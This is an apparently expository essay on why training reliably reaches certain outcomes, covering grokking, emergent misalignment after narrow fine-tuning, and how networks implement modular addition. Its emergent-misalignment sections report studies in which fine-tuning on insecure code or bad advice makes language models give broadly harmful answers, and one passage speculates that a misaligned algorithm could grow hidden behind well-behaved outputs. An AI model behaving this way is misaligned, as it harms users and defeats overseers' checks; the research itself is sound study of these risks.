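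Training ten copies of a large model is expensive, but developers can use the two kinds of consistency to choose cheaper checks. If runs agree at the end but change late, testing a finished model from an earlier run is more informative than testing the current model halfway through training. If runs differ but settle early, developers have to test the current run, and can stop it as soon as it enters the wrong cluster. If neither kind of consistency holds, they have to wait until the current run ends and test the finished model.

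## Late generalisation and misalignment after narrow fine-tuning as test cases

In grokking, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than guessing on new ones, then gets the new ones right after much more training. A check halfway through training is therefore especially misleading. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in transformers learning modular arithmetic. Several teams have reproduced both grokking and another surprising result, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow subject leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Both recur often enough to test the three premises of an equilibrium explanation: that the outcome is reliable, that it is robust, and that a feature of the loss landscape accounts for both.

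### A two-parameter network that groks

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) demonstrates grokking in the linear network ax₁ + bx₂, trained to add using only the example 1 + 1 = 2. Plain gradient descent again stops on the line of zero loss, which here is a + b = 2. It leaves a − b unchanged, so the network gets most other sums wrong. With weight decay, the network keeps moving along the line towards smaller weights and ends near a = b = 1.

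The second stage takes much longer than the first. With half the squared error as the loss, a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance of a + b from its final value by 0.79, and a − b by 0.99. After 10 steps the network nearly fits its example, but 90 per cent of the initial difference between a and b remains. That difference takes about 300 steps to fall to 5 per cent. Both weights are then close to 0.95, slightly below 1 because of the weight decay.

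This network reaches the same solution wherever it starts, and the starting point only modestly affects how long it takes. Doubling the initial difference adds about 70 steps, while doubling the weight decay roughly halves the number of steps. But the network learns addition only because addition has the smallest weights of all the rules that fit the training example. If the intended rule had been "double the first number", which also gives 2 for that example, weight decay would have moved the network away from it.

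### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that something similar happens in transformers. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores a network converts into probabilities. One family of circuits memorises the training examples and another computes the general rule. Even when the network gets every training example right, larger logits lower the loss by making it more confident, but they usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm, the length of its parameter vector.

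On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but that training builds more slowly. The memorising circuit therefore forms first, but the loss including the penalty can still fall if the general circuit grows and the memorising one shrinks. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two lookup tables in place of the circuits, and the test loss fell late, as in grokking. The test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables could grow equally fast.

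The account also predicts how the outcome depends on the amount of data. A general circuit can handle another example without changing, but a memorising circuit has to store it. Suppose a general circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce logits of a certain size, while a memorising circuit needs 20 for 1,000 examples and 40 for 3,000. The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so the memorising circuit has the lower penalty at 1,000 examples and the higher one at 3,000. The two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size somewhere in between. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it shouldn't change that size.

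Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113:

- Efficiency: networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed a larger norm for the same logits as the dataset grew. Networks that relied on the general circuit did not.
- Ungrokking: networks that had learned addition from the full dataset lost it when training continued on a small enough part of that dataset. Test accuracy fell sharply below a certain size.
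- Weight decay: the drop occurred at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay tested.
- Semi-grokking: near the critical size, the two circuits might share the work and produce middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way.

Ungrokking is the most informative result for an equilibrium explanation. These networks already had the general circuit, and it still gave the right answers on the remaining examples. If the outcome depended mainly on what a network had learned first, they should have kept it. This resembles changing the resources needed to raise sons in Fisher's model and finding that the sex ratio moves as predicted. However, the theory doesn't predict the critical size, so Varma and colleagues had to estimate it from experiments.

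The semi-grokking result is weaker because the theory allowed it without requiring it, and the researchers chose dataset sizes where lucky seeds might produce it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Near the critical dataset size, a network's behaviour after any practical amount of training can therefore depend on whether training started from random parameters or from a network that had already grokked.

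### Grokking without shrinking weights

Varma and colleagues regard their explanation's reliance on weight decay as its main limitation, because networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that the optimiser's implicit bias has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay in networks whose norm rose throughout training. This refutes the idea that the norm must fall for grokking to occur. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency account, which compares the norms of two circuits at equal logits, because without weight decay the logits can keep growing too.

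When weight decay is strong, the weight norm marks the transition well. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks with a weight decay of 3 grokked at norms of 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of step sizes, although their grokking times varied sevenfold. The norm at grokking rose to about 55 and 63 with weaker weight decay, so there is no universal threshold. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that changing the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, affected how quickly networks reached the threshold but not its value.

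The learning rule can prevent grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained by backpropagation, which computes the true gradient, grokked modular addition with several optimisers. Networks trained by feedback alignment, which uses an approximate signal instead, fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The same happened with an optimiser that used only the signs of the gradients. The paper's explanation is that weight decay normally removes weight along directions that don't affect the training outputs, like a − b in the small network, but feedback alignment and sign-only updates can keep it there. The amount of weight left in those directions distinguished networks that grokked from those that didn't in all nine configurations tested, with three seeds each.

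### Relaxation towards a larger region

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* explains late generalisation by volume rather than efficiency. It compares memorisation to the rapid cooling that forms glass, and generalisation to the slow relaxation that follows, as the network moves towards the kind of solution that fills the most parameter space at that loss.

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on half of the 4,489 possible problems in arithmetic modulo 67. They used Yang and colleagues' method to estimate volume as a function of training loss and test accuracy. For the rules x + y and x² + y, the highest-volume networks with low training loss generalised. For x³ + xy² + y, which networks never learned in ordinary training, the highest-volume networks with low training loss also failed to generalise, although some reached about 20 per cent accuracy. Volume therefore matched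 the outcome of training for all three rules.

Rubin and colleagues had earlier described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like freezing, in which the network has to cross a barrier. The volume estimates showed no barrier between memorising and generalising networks. But the method groups networks only by training loss and test accuracy, so barriers could still separate networks that match on both. This evidence therefore doesn't show that every memorising network has a barrier-free path to a generalising one.

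Two interventions support the analogy. Fixing the weight norm at 30 largely removed the delay and kept training close to the highest-volume networks as the loss fell. The second intervention was a new optimiser, WanD, which adds random noise and steers away from levels of training loss that it has already visited often. WanD learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as AdamW, but with almost no gap between training and test accuracy. The network's weight norm rose to about 175, so small weights aren't necessary for a general solution. So far WanD has worked only on arithmetic tasks, where it is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation.

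The efficiency and volume accounts may partly describe the same thing. If a circuit uses few parameters, the others are free to vary, so the solution has a large volume. But the efficiency account attributes the network's movement to a penalty on large weights, while the volume account attributes it to exploration of a larger region. The published volume estimates all use half of the possible problems. Repeating them with less data could help compare the two accounts. If volume explains ungrokking, memorising networks should begin to fill most of the low-loss space at about the critical dataset size.

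*The Grokked Illusion* raises a doubt about how far the relaxation goes. Its AdamW network and its high-entropy network had the same weight norm and perfect test accuracy, but very different weights. The effective rank of one attention matrix, which measures how many independent directions the matrix uses, was 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the high-entropy network. A network can therefore match the test accuracy of the largest region without being typical of it. But the comparison involves only one original network of each kind, and the AdamW network had trained for only 120 epochs, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

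### What remains of the delay

Neither account predicts how long grokking takes from the shape of the landscape alone. Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits develop more slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. In the glass account, the delay comes from weak gradients once the training loss is low. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) objects that this account doesn't describe how the network moves through the landscape, because the volume estimates show only that general solutions are accessible.

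*How to explain grokking* (2024) does offer a formula. While a network memorises, the gradient pushes it steadily, so the distance it covers is proportional to the number of steps. It then wanders at random on the valley floor, where distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If both stages cover similar distances, the number of steps in the second is about the square of the number in the first, so a thousand steps of memorising would be followed by about a million of wandering. This can't be a general law, since weight decay adds a steady push along the floor. With strong weight decay, the transformers in the glass study needed only about 2,000 steps.

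The random seed seems to matter little for the delay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten configurations with five seeds each. Within a configuration, the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8 per cent of its mean, and at most 18 per cent. Random initialisation accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the delay, though that share would be larger in a study that varied the other settings less. Most of the delay in these experiments depends on the training recipe, which an equilibrium explanation has to specify anyway.

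Some of the variation between runs depends on the course each run took during training. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), a constant in the formula for the delay varied by 32 per cent over 13 seeds. Hu, Chen and Saphra (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, divided training runs into stages, much as van der Wal and colleagues did, and found "detour" stages that only some runs pass through. Those runs converge more slowly. To explain why one run grokked later than another with the same recipe, we would need to know which stages each went through.

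The initialisation matters more if researchers change its distribution as well as the seed. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) shifted the average initial weight away from zero, which greatly lengthened the delay before generalisation. Setting all the weights after the embedding layer to the same constant prevented learning altogether.

The reliability premise has been shown for generalisation itself, at least on modular arithmetic with suitable settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports the outcomes of 17,360 runs on modular division. The network generalised in 98 per cent of them: in 13,407 runs it did so after it had fitted the training data, and in 3,583 it did so without a delay. In 369 of the 370 unresolved runs, the network had not reached the training threshold either. Eventual generalisation was therefore more reliable than the delay, which appeared in 77 per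 cent of runs.

Experiments with few runs can mislead. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with 12,000 parameters, describes three apparent discoveries from single runs, including that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking. All three disappeared when the researchers used more random seeds. The share of runs that grokked also rose and then fell as weight decay increased, so how reliably these networks grok depends on that setting.

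The evidence partly supports the robustness premise. Generalisation survives large changes in step size and a change of seed, but not every change of learning rule. It may not survive very long training either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks without weight decay can lose the test accuracy they gained, whereas a small amount of weight decay kept it near its peak.

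Experiments have also partly confirmed the landscape premise. When Varma and colleagues changed the dataset size, the outcome changed as their theory predicted, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But efficiency under weight decay doesn't fully explain why grokking also happens without weight decay, and nobody has tested whether volume predicts the critical dataset size.

### Misalignment that spreads from narrow data

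In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, while models trained on matched control data did not. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, created other narrow datasets that have this effect. They note that experts surveyed before the original result was published found it highly unexpected.

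*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. This evidence covers more varied starting points than McCoy's experiment with BERT, because different model families come from different pre-training runs. But researchers usually report the share of a model's answers that are misaligned, whereas reliability is the share of training runs that produce a misaligned model. An average of 40 per cent could mean that every run produces a model that misbehaves in 40 per cent of its answers, or that 40 per cent of runs produce a model that always misbehaves.

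The measure is also uncertain. A second language model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that scores for the same answers change substantially with the choice of judge or threshold. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The evidence therefore only partly supports the reliability premise, because many set-ups produce the effect but these studies don't establish how often it fails to appear across many seeds.

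### Teaching a model to misbehave in one subject only

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice rewards bad answers about medicine but neither rewards nor penalises answers on other subjects. A model could reduce the loss by becoming harmful in general or only about medicine. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo investigated why training finds the general solution, starting by forcing a model to learn the narrow one.

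Adding good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that was misaligned only in medicine. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned. With less bad advice, it learned neither narrow nor broad misalignment well. The researchers then penalised changes in behaviour outside medicine by adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model, measured on examples from other subjects.

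| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, the general tendency was still present but too weak to show. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions only when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to its parameters.

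Turner and Soligo compared the narrow and general solutions as a single trained steering vector added to the model's internal activity, and as LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. All of these acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model. To measure efficiency, the researchers scaled each solution to a range of norms and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then each had a higher loss than the general one.

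To measure stability, they replaced a trained vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this changes the direction without changing the length. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80 per cent of the original x remains. For every noise level, the loss of the narrow solution increased more. This test also avoids the rescaling objection to flatness in one respect. Multiplying one LoRA matrix by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves their product the same, and the noise scales with each matrix.

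In a third test, they trained the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters moved to the general solution. This is the most direct evidence about attraction, because training started where the narrow outcome should be most likely. It also suggests that the narrow solutions were not stable minima of the ordinary training loss, and that only the penalty kept the parameters there. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually produced a narrow one, as expected if the penalty changes the landscape.

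The general solution is efficient in both grokking and emergent misalignment, but in grokking it is slow to build, so the network memorises first. In emergent misalignment it is apparently quick to learn, so there is no long phase in which the model learns only the narrow solution. The delay in generalising also disappeared in Varma's simulation when training built the memorising and general circuits at the same speed.

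The general solution fits the medical examples better, which is surprising because a narrow one could in principle give the same medical answers. In the discussion below the post, its authors suggested that a narrow model has to recognise whether a question is medical and sometimes fails. Suppose the general model gives each training answer a probability of 0.6. The narrow model gives 0.7 in 95 per cent of cases, but 0.001 in the other 5 per cent, when it misses the medical context. Its average probability is higher, but its average loss is 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the general model, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A reader doubted this explanation, arguing that language models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical.

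The evidence partly supports the landscape premise for efficiency and stability, though it comes from only one kind of harmful advice. The premise is untested for volume, because the noise test explores only the surroundings of solutions that training has already found and doesn't estimate how much low-loss space each kind of solution fills. Turner and Soligo also ask why pre-training gives language models such an efficient representation of misalignment. That question is about training history, and we can't answer it from the landscape around the finished chat model.

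### Rival explanations

Several explanations are based on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises two studies in which fine-tuning appears to make the model adopt a harmful persona. One found an internal feature for an "evil persona" that is strongly active in misaligned models. The other found directions in the model's activity that researchers could use to reduce the misalignment. These findings are compatible with the efficiency account, because a persona the model already has could be what makes the general solution easy to learn.

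Another possibility is that fine-tuning erases earlier safety training, a form of catastrophic forgetting. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this. They made two datasets of human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, one from the most upvoted answers and one from the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either one produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. A harmful persona is unlikely to explain why good answers had this effect, so part of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning itself.

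These datasets also help answer another objection. A reader of Turner and Soligo's post pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model trained on this advice might learn that instruction more easily than a rule that applies only to medicine. People wrote the forum answers, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on such instructions.

Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation either. If fine-tuning only removed safety training, the misaligned model should behave much like the original pre-trained one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' harmlessness scores question by question and found average correlations of about 0.3, or only about 9 per cent shared variance. The typical scores also usually differed. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in its later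 score, so earlier training partly determines which questions go wrong.

### Changing the schedule and repeating the cycle

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a training path that avoids broad misalignment while reaching the same or a lower training loss. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using five schedules for the step size, some of which raised it repeatedly during training. They found only small improvements in behaviour on general questions, and these shrank as they tested more answers. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or several minima with the same problem. An equilibrium explanation works in either case, but five schedules for one model and dataset cover a narrow range of paths.

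In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier misalignment affects later training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first phase produced misalignment, and about 40 examples of good advice were enough to reverse it. The second round of bad advice had little effect. This looked like path-dependence, as if the good advice had made the model resistant to becoming misaligned again.

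But the good answers in the dataset were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice did misalign the model again, and the rapid realignment largely disappeared. The apparent resistance therefore came from the difference in length. The evidence partly supports the robustness premise for emergent misalignment. The effect survived changes of schedule and a round of good advice, but in this experiment whether it returned depended on answer length.

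## What basin explanations say about a network's internal mechanisms

Researchers can know that a behaviour survives changes of seed, schedule and data without knowing which parts of the network produce it. They usually look for those parts in the finished network. Saphra calls this "interpretability creationism", because it ignores how the network developed during training. An explanation based on the loss landscape also leaves out the history of a particular run, so her criticism might seem to apply there too.

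### Leftovers and side effects

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra points out that networks change as they train. A language model, for example, first predicts words from the few words before them and learns grammar later. Some of its parts may therefore have lost their function, like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects of training that never had a function, or may have mattered only because something else developed from them, as complex eyes developed from simple light sensors. Any of these could look like a working part in the finished network.

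The usual checks can be misleading about what a part of a network does. Observing that a part responds to verbs doesn't show that the output depends on it. Removing the part is a stronger test, but other parts may have become entangled with it, so removing it can do damage that has little to do with its apparent function. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of a neuron that makes a model worse at French when switched off. This may happen because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the network, rather than because it has a specific role in French.

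In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra discusses a real case, the attention heads in BERT that link a verb to its subject or object. One team observed these heads in 2019, and another found that removing them did more harm than removing other heads. But across 25 separately trained models, Saphra and her colleagues found no significant correlation between how strongly a model had this structure and either its loss or its score on a grammar test, so the structure could have been a side effect.

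The researchers then followed three new runs through training. The structure appeared abruptly at about step 20,000, together with a sharp drop in the loss, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. When they suppressed the structure during training, the model's grammar scores stayed poor. When they encouraged it, the structure and the jump in grammar scores both came earlier.

Saphra suggests that the 25 models may have differed too little in this structure for a correlation to show. If so, reliable learning makes it harder to identify working parts by comparing seeds, because a part that every run develops to the same degree can't explain differences between runs. The training experiment shows that learning grammar depends on the structure, but the finished model might no longer use that structure.

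### What the landscape leaves out

Saphra accepts that some claims require no training history. A finished network is enough to show that certain neurons respond to a certain property, just as people knew that eyes see long before they knew how eyes evolved. She also says that watching training can't establish causes without interventions.

Equilibrium explanations offer another reply. If nearly every path leads to reliance on word overlap, we can explain why run 3 relies on it without knowing which path run 3 took. But this explains only the behaviour. Suppose run 3 also contains a unit that tracks sentence length. The unit lowered the loss during the first few hundred steps but no longer affects the output. The explanation for the network's reliance on word overlap would be the same with or without that unit.

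Geometry can explain why unused leftovers in a network persist. They lie along directions in which the loss is flat, so plain gradient descent leaves them unchanged, though weight decay or noise may remove them. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, changing a − b in the network ax₁ + bx₂ while keeping a + b fixed doesn't affect the loss. A broad low-loss region has many flat directions, so it can contain many leftovers, but we can't infer from its breadth which ones a particular run has accumulated.

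Calling part of a network a leftover means claiming that it does little now but once did more. We can test whether it does little now by studying the finished network, as long as we allow for entanglement, but we need checkpoints from training to test whether it once did more.

Even a claim about basins may need evidence from checkpoints saved during training. Before Juneja, Saphra and their co-authors could say that their sentence-pair classifiers had entered different basins, they had to rule out the possibility that some runs were only slower, which would make one cluster an earlier stage of the other. The checkpoints counted against this.

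### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is a good test of whether networks with the same behaviour share a mechanism, because researchers can check every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition in which sums wrap around to 0 at 59. The networks represent each number as a list of values called an embedding, and the embeddings often form a circle. There are two ways to add numbers on a circle, which are easiest to see on a 12-hour clock.

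The "clock" algorithm adds angles. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90, so their sum is 390 degrees, or one o'clock. A network that represents angles as coordinates of points on a circle has to multiply those coordinates to add the angles, and attention makes that possible.

The "pizza" algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line through the centre that joins half past twelve and half past six. So does the midpoint of 8 and 5, and of any other pair that adds up to 1 on a clock face. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. This requires absolute values, which rectified units can easily compute.

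The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The scores that the algorithms give to a possible answer c reflect this:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the pizza score is zero when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right.

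The extra factor also helps identify the algorithm, because only in a pizza network should the correct answer's score depend strongly on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues used this test while varying the attention rate, a setting that runs from 0, where attention is uniform and fixed, to 1, where it works normally. Among networks with circular embeddings and perfect accuracy, low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high ones mostly produced clocks. The transition was sharp, and it occurred at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Networks that give the same answer to every possible question can therefore use different algorithms.

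Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues used a strict criterion for circularity and a wide range of attention rates, which probably explains much of the difference. The difference also shows that a mechanism can recur across many studies with similar set-ups and still appear in only a minority of networks when the set-ups vary more.

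In one of the pizza networks, the embeddings formed six circles. Three of them were enough for 99.7 per cent accuracy, while the other three alone gave only 16.7 per cent. Numbers that are opposite each other on the main circles are close together on the weaker ones. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker circles formed early to correct the main circles' mistakes, and that weight decay later reduced their role. Testing this would require examining earlier stages of training, because the finished network shows only that the weaker circles contribute little.

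### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 13 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors as 15 can, but a network can do something similar with circles.

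The circles in Zhong's pizza network together single out one answer, though each alone leaves several candidates. On the first main circle, neighbouring numbers are 7 apart, so a unit tuned to the answer 10 responds most to 10 and almost as much to 3 and 17. On the second circle, neighbours are 20 apart, so the closest alternatives to 10 are 30 and 49. If each circle adds a score between −1 and 1, the first two together give 10 a score of 2 and the next-best answers 1.86. Adding the third circle raises the correct answer's score to 3 and the next-best score to only 1.94.

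McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed to separate the correct answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which sums wrap around. If the circles are chosen at random, four are enough at modulus 59, and six at modulus 590, for an even chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. The number of circles in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. In most set-ups, they could replace the units' responses with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, though the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

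*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the disc of midpoints in a pizza network is a flattened version of a shape that other networks use. It also argues that networks trained on this task tend to arrange their final scores in the same way.

Whether this amounts to one mechanism depends on how much detail we require. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a faithful explanation has to match the network's activity at each layer as well as its outputs. Clock and pizza networks differ by that standard, because when the inputs are opposite numbers, the midpoint vector in a pizza network shrinks to almost nothing, while the corresponding vector in a clock network keeps its length. McCracken's template covers both because it doesn't specify how the network computes each response.

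Both descriptions can be correct. We need to know whether a network is a clock or a pizza to predict which sums it will get wrong after someone removes a circle, but the template is enough to understand why networks need only a handful of circles. A geometric explanation of why networks combine a few circles might hold at every attention rate, while an explanation of why they learn the clock has to specify the rate.

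The template doesn't fully explain the number of circles either. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding use nearly all the possible frequencies, about 30 at modulus 59. Adding a layer or a trained embedding reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

### The same features in different encodings

Two networks can also use the same features but store them differently. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that showed "steady learning", where training and test accuracy rose together. They kept the data, architecture and regularisation fixed and changed only the size of the initial weights. One task was addition modulo 113. The other was to classify a 16 × 16 grid of magnets, each pointing up or down, as ordered or disordered.

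Both kinds of training led to the same features. In the magnet task, the activity of every unit in the final layer closely tracked the energy of the grid. In the addition task, most units responded to waves of a single frequency. A measure of this concentration, which is 0.5 for an evenly mixed sine and cosine of one frequency, averaged 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, reports shared features in a third task, recognizing handwritten digits.

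The networks differed in how many weights they could lose. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer, measured accuracy as the share of deleted weights rose from 0 to 100 per cent, and calculated

c = 1 / (1 − average accuracy)

A network that works perfectly until half its weights are removed and then fails completely has c = 2, and one that lasts until 90 per cent are removed has c = 10. On the addition task, some steadily trained networks were far more compressible than the ones that grokked. With stronger weight decay, one set-up could lose 95 per cent of its weights with a 5 per cent drop in accuracy. But in that extreme case the concentration measure fell by nearly a factor of ten, so the features were no longer quite the same. The steadily trained networks' advantage in compressibility disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200.

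Manning-Coe and colleagues were surprised to find no relation between compressibility and the learning coefficient λ. This can happen even in the network ax₁ + bx₂. When it trains on the input (1, 1) with the target 1, every solution on the line a + b = 1 has λ = ½. At (a, b) = (1, 0) we can delete b without changing the output, but at (0.5, 0.5) deleting either weight halves the output. Compressibility depends on whether the unused directions line up with individual weights, whereas λ stays the same under a change of coordinates. A low λ therefore doesn't imply that a network is easy to prune or that its mechanism is easy to read.

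### Explanations that change when a model is retrained

Researchers rarely know what algorithm a network has learned from an ordinary data set, so they often estimate how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) used SHAP to do this for hundreds of separately trained models. For each model, she averaged the contributions over cases near the decision boundary, then looked for clusters among the averages.

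Networks that classified breast tumours formed a single cluster. Networks that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year were trained 200 times on each of five splits of the data, and they formed two clusters on every split. Average accuracy was about 85 per cent and hardly varied between runs. Judging from the reported entropies, the smaller cluster contained between 34 and 41 per cent of the runs. One of the biggest differences between the clusters was how much weight their networks gave to capital gains.

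Training the income model a second time would therefore have had a good chance of producing the other explanation. But Bensmail cautions that the clusters needn't correspond to true mechanisms and may partly reflect the explanation method. The clusters were also only moderately separated, scoring 0.41 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct.

Bensmail calls these clusters "explanatory basins", but they are not basins in the loss landscape. In her experiments with logistic regression, the cluster a model fell into depended on the strength of the penalty on its weights. With this kind of penalty, the loss has a single minimum, so the clusters can't come from separate valleys in one landscape. Different explanations can also occur within one valley, since the linearly connected solutions (a, b) = (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) of ax₁ + bx₂ rank the two inputs in opposite order of importance.

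### One basin, several algorithms

The essay *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* argues that a basin can contain more than one algorithm, so we can't necessarily identify a network's mechanism from its position in the landscape. Its example is grokking. Work by Neel Nanda and others showed that circuits for the general rule start to form almost as soon as training begins, while memorisation still determines nearly all of the output. This conflicts with a common picture of grokking, in which the network first settles in a basin for memorisation and later moves into a basin for the general rule.

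A simple landscape can behave this way. Let m be the strength of a memorising circuit and g that of a general one, both starting at zero, with the loss

L = (1 − m)² + 0.01(1 − g)²

The general circuit accounts for only 1 per cent of the initial loss, so a plot of the loss would mostly show memorisation. But gradient descent strengthens both circuits from the first step. With a step size of 0.1, the memorising circuit's strength, m, covers about 99 per cent of the distance to its final value in 20 steps, and the general circuit's strength, g, covers about 4 per cent. After 1,500 steps, g has covered 95 per cent. The landscape is a bowl with one minimum, so it is a single basin of attraction. A straight low-loss line also joins the memorising network at (1, 0) to the network at (1, 1), which has both circuits.

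One commenter replied that this uses the word "basin" too loosely. Under the commenter's stricter definition, two points share a basin only if internal symmetries relate them, so that they implement exactly the same algorithm. A network that gains a small piece of circuitry therefore moves to another basin, and a grokking network passes through dozens of them. Each basin then has one algorithm by definition, but we would have to identify the algorithm before we could draw the basin's boundary, so the basin could not help us find the algorithm.

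Another commenter cited evidence that linearly connected text classifiers tend to generalise alike. A reply noted that those results concern straight lines, and that curved low-loss paths can join networks with different mechanisms. Straight-line tests give useful evidence about strategies in such cases, but the bowl shows that two networks can pass one without sharing a mechanism.

It is also unclear how often circuits develop before performance improves. Manning-Coe and colleagues found internal progress during the plateau before generalisation in the addition task, but no sign of it in the magnet task. Their measures may have missed it there, or the general solution may have formed late.

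The essay speculates that a misaligned algorithm might develop in the background even if developers gave a well-behaved one a very large basin in the hope of keeping the model aligned. This could happen if the misaligned algorithm could reach a lower loss, and the well-behaved one might still produce most of the outputs while it developed. The objection is to predicting a network's future algorithm from the one that currently dominates. It doesn't refute geometric explanation, because in the bowl the shape of the landscape still determines where both circuits end up.

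### Tracking the learning coefficient through training

Geometry may also help researchers decide when to look inside a network. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimates the learning coefficient at successive points in transformer training, in two settings, and compares it with the test loss and with measures of the network's internal structure and behaviour. The paper describes the result as preliminary evidence of a fundamental link between the landscape's geometry and the network's development.

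Such a link would be useful because the loss can fall for many reasons. If it falls while λ stays constant, training may be refining structure the network already has. If λ rises as the loss falls, the network has probably gained structure that constrains more of its parameters, and if λ falls too, the network probably does the same thing in a simpler way. Developers could then focus detailed analysis on checkpoints near these changes in λ. The estimate would not show what had changed in the network, and it might not change visibly if a circuit grew as gradually as g does in the bowl.

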